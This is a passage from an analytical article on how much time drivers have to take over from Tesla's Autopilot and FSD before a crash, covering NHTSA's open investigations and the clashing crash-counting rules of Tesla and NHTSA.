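Here $t_{off}$ is the time from when the driver has control to the impact. A driver needs about 1.7 seconds, which is one second to react plus the 0.68 seconds that the earlier example allowed for a last-moment sidestep at 100 km/h. In the emergency-scene crashes, drivers had on average less than one second after Autopilot ended its control. In Houston, if Musk's figure is right, Saint Amour had four seconds. A driver who takes over deliberately needs less time, having already reacted when the system switches off. What a disengagement means therefore depends on whether the driver chose it, caused it by accident or was surprised by it.

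Tesla accepts part of this reasoning in its crash statistics. It counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if Autopilot switched off within five seconds before impact and an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Under that timing rule, a disengagement four seconds before impact would not exclude the Houston crash.

### NHTSA's open investigations of FSD

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD on and a series of crashes, Digital Trends reports. The violations included running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. The agency said it would examine whether drivers had any warning, or enough time to respond, when the car did something unexpected.

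This is close to the dispute in Brea, where the driver described an unexpected path through a turn and an alert that came halfway through it. If NHTSA obtains the logs for similar turns, it could measure how long drivers had between the first sign of trouble and the point where they could no longer avoid the wrong lane. That would be more informative than the number of violations, because a driver can easily stop a car that creeps towards a red light but may be unable to correct one that swings across a lane.

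The other investigation, which NHTSA upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026, covers about 3.2 million cars and concerns glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. It followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is concerned that FSD may fail to detect when its cameras are impaired, or fail to warn the driver adequately. A driver who gets no warning has to notice the problem from the car's behavior, and by then it may be too late. Digital Trends also describes a driver who said FSD failed to slow down for a moving train at a crossing in fog, and who swerved at the last moment.

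Neither investigation appears to have produced a final finding by early December 2026, and NHTSA has not published an analysis of how quickly or successfully drivers intervene when FSD makes a mistake.

### Conflicts that leave no crash report

Most takeovers end without a crash. A driver who pulls an FSD car back from the wrong lane has no reason to contact the police and probably won't write to NHTSA either. Crash reports alone therefore can't show how often takeovers end in a crash. If investigators knew of 50 crashes after late takeovers, the rate would be one in ten if drivers had made 500 takeovers in similar situations, but one in 100,000 if they had made 5 million.

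Carmakers with connected cars could count these takeovers, but a count of all disengagements would mix drivers who were avoiding a collision with drivers who just wanted to park. Separately counting cases in which the driver steered or braked hard within a second or two of taking over would help. The data would still show only how forcefully drivers acted, not whether they felt the car was resisting them.

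Calculating crashes per mile requires a complete count of crashes and the distance driven with the system on. The Standing General Order provides no mileage. NHTSA has also been investigating whether Tesla reported its Autopilot and FSD crashes properly, according to Electrek. Tesla publishes mileage, but combining it with NHTSA's crash counts would mix two definitions, because Tesla counts crashes in which the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
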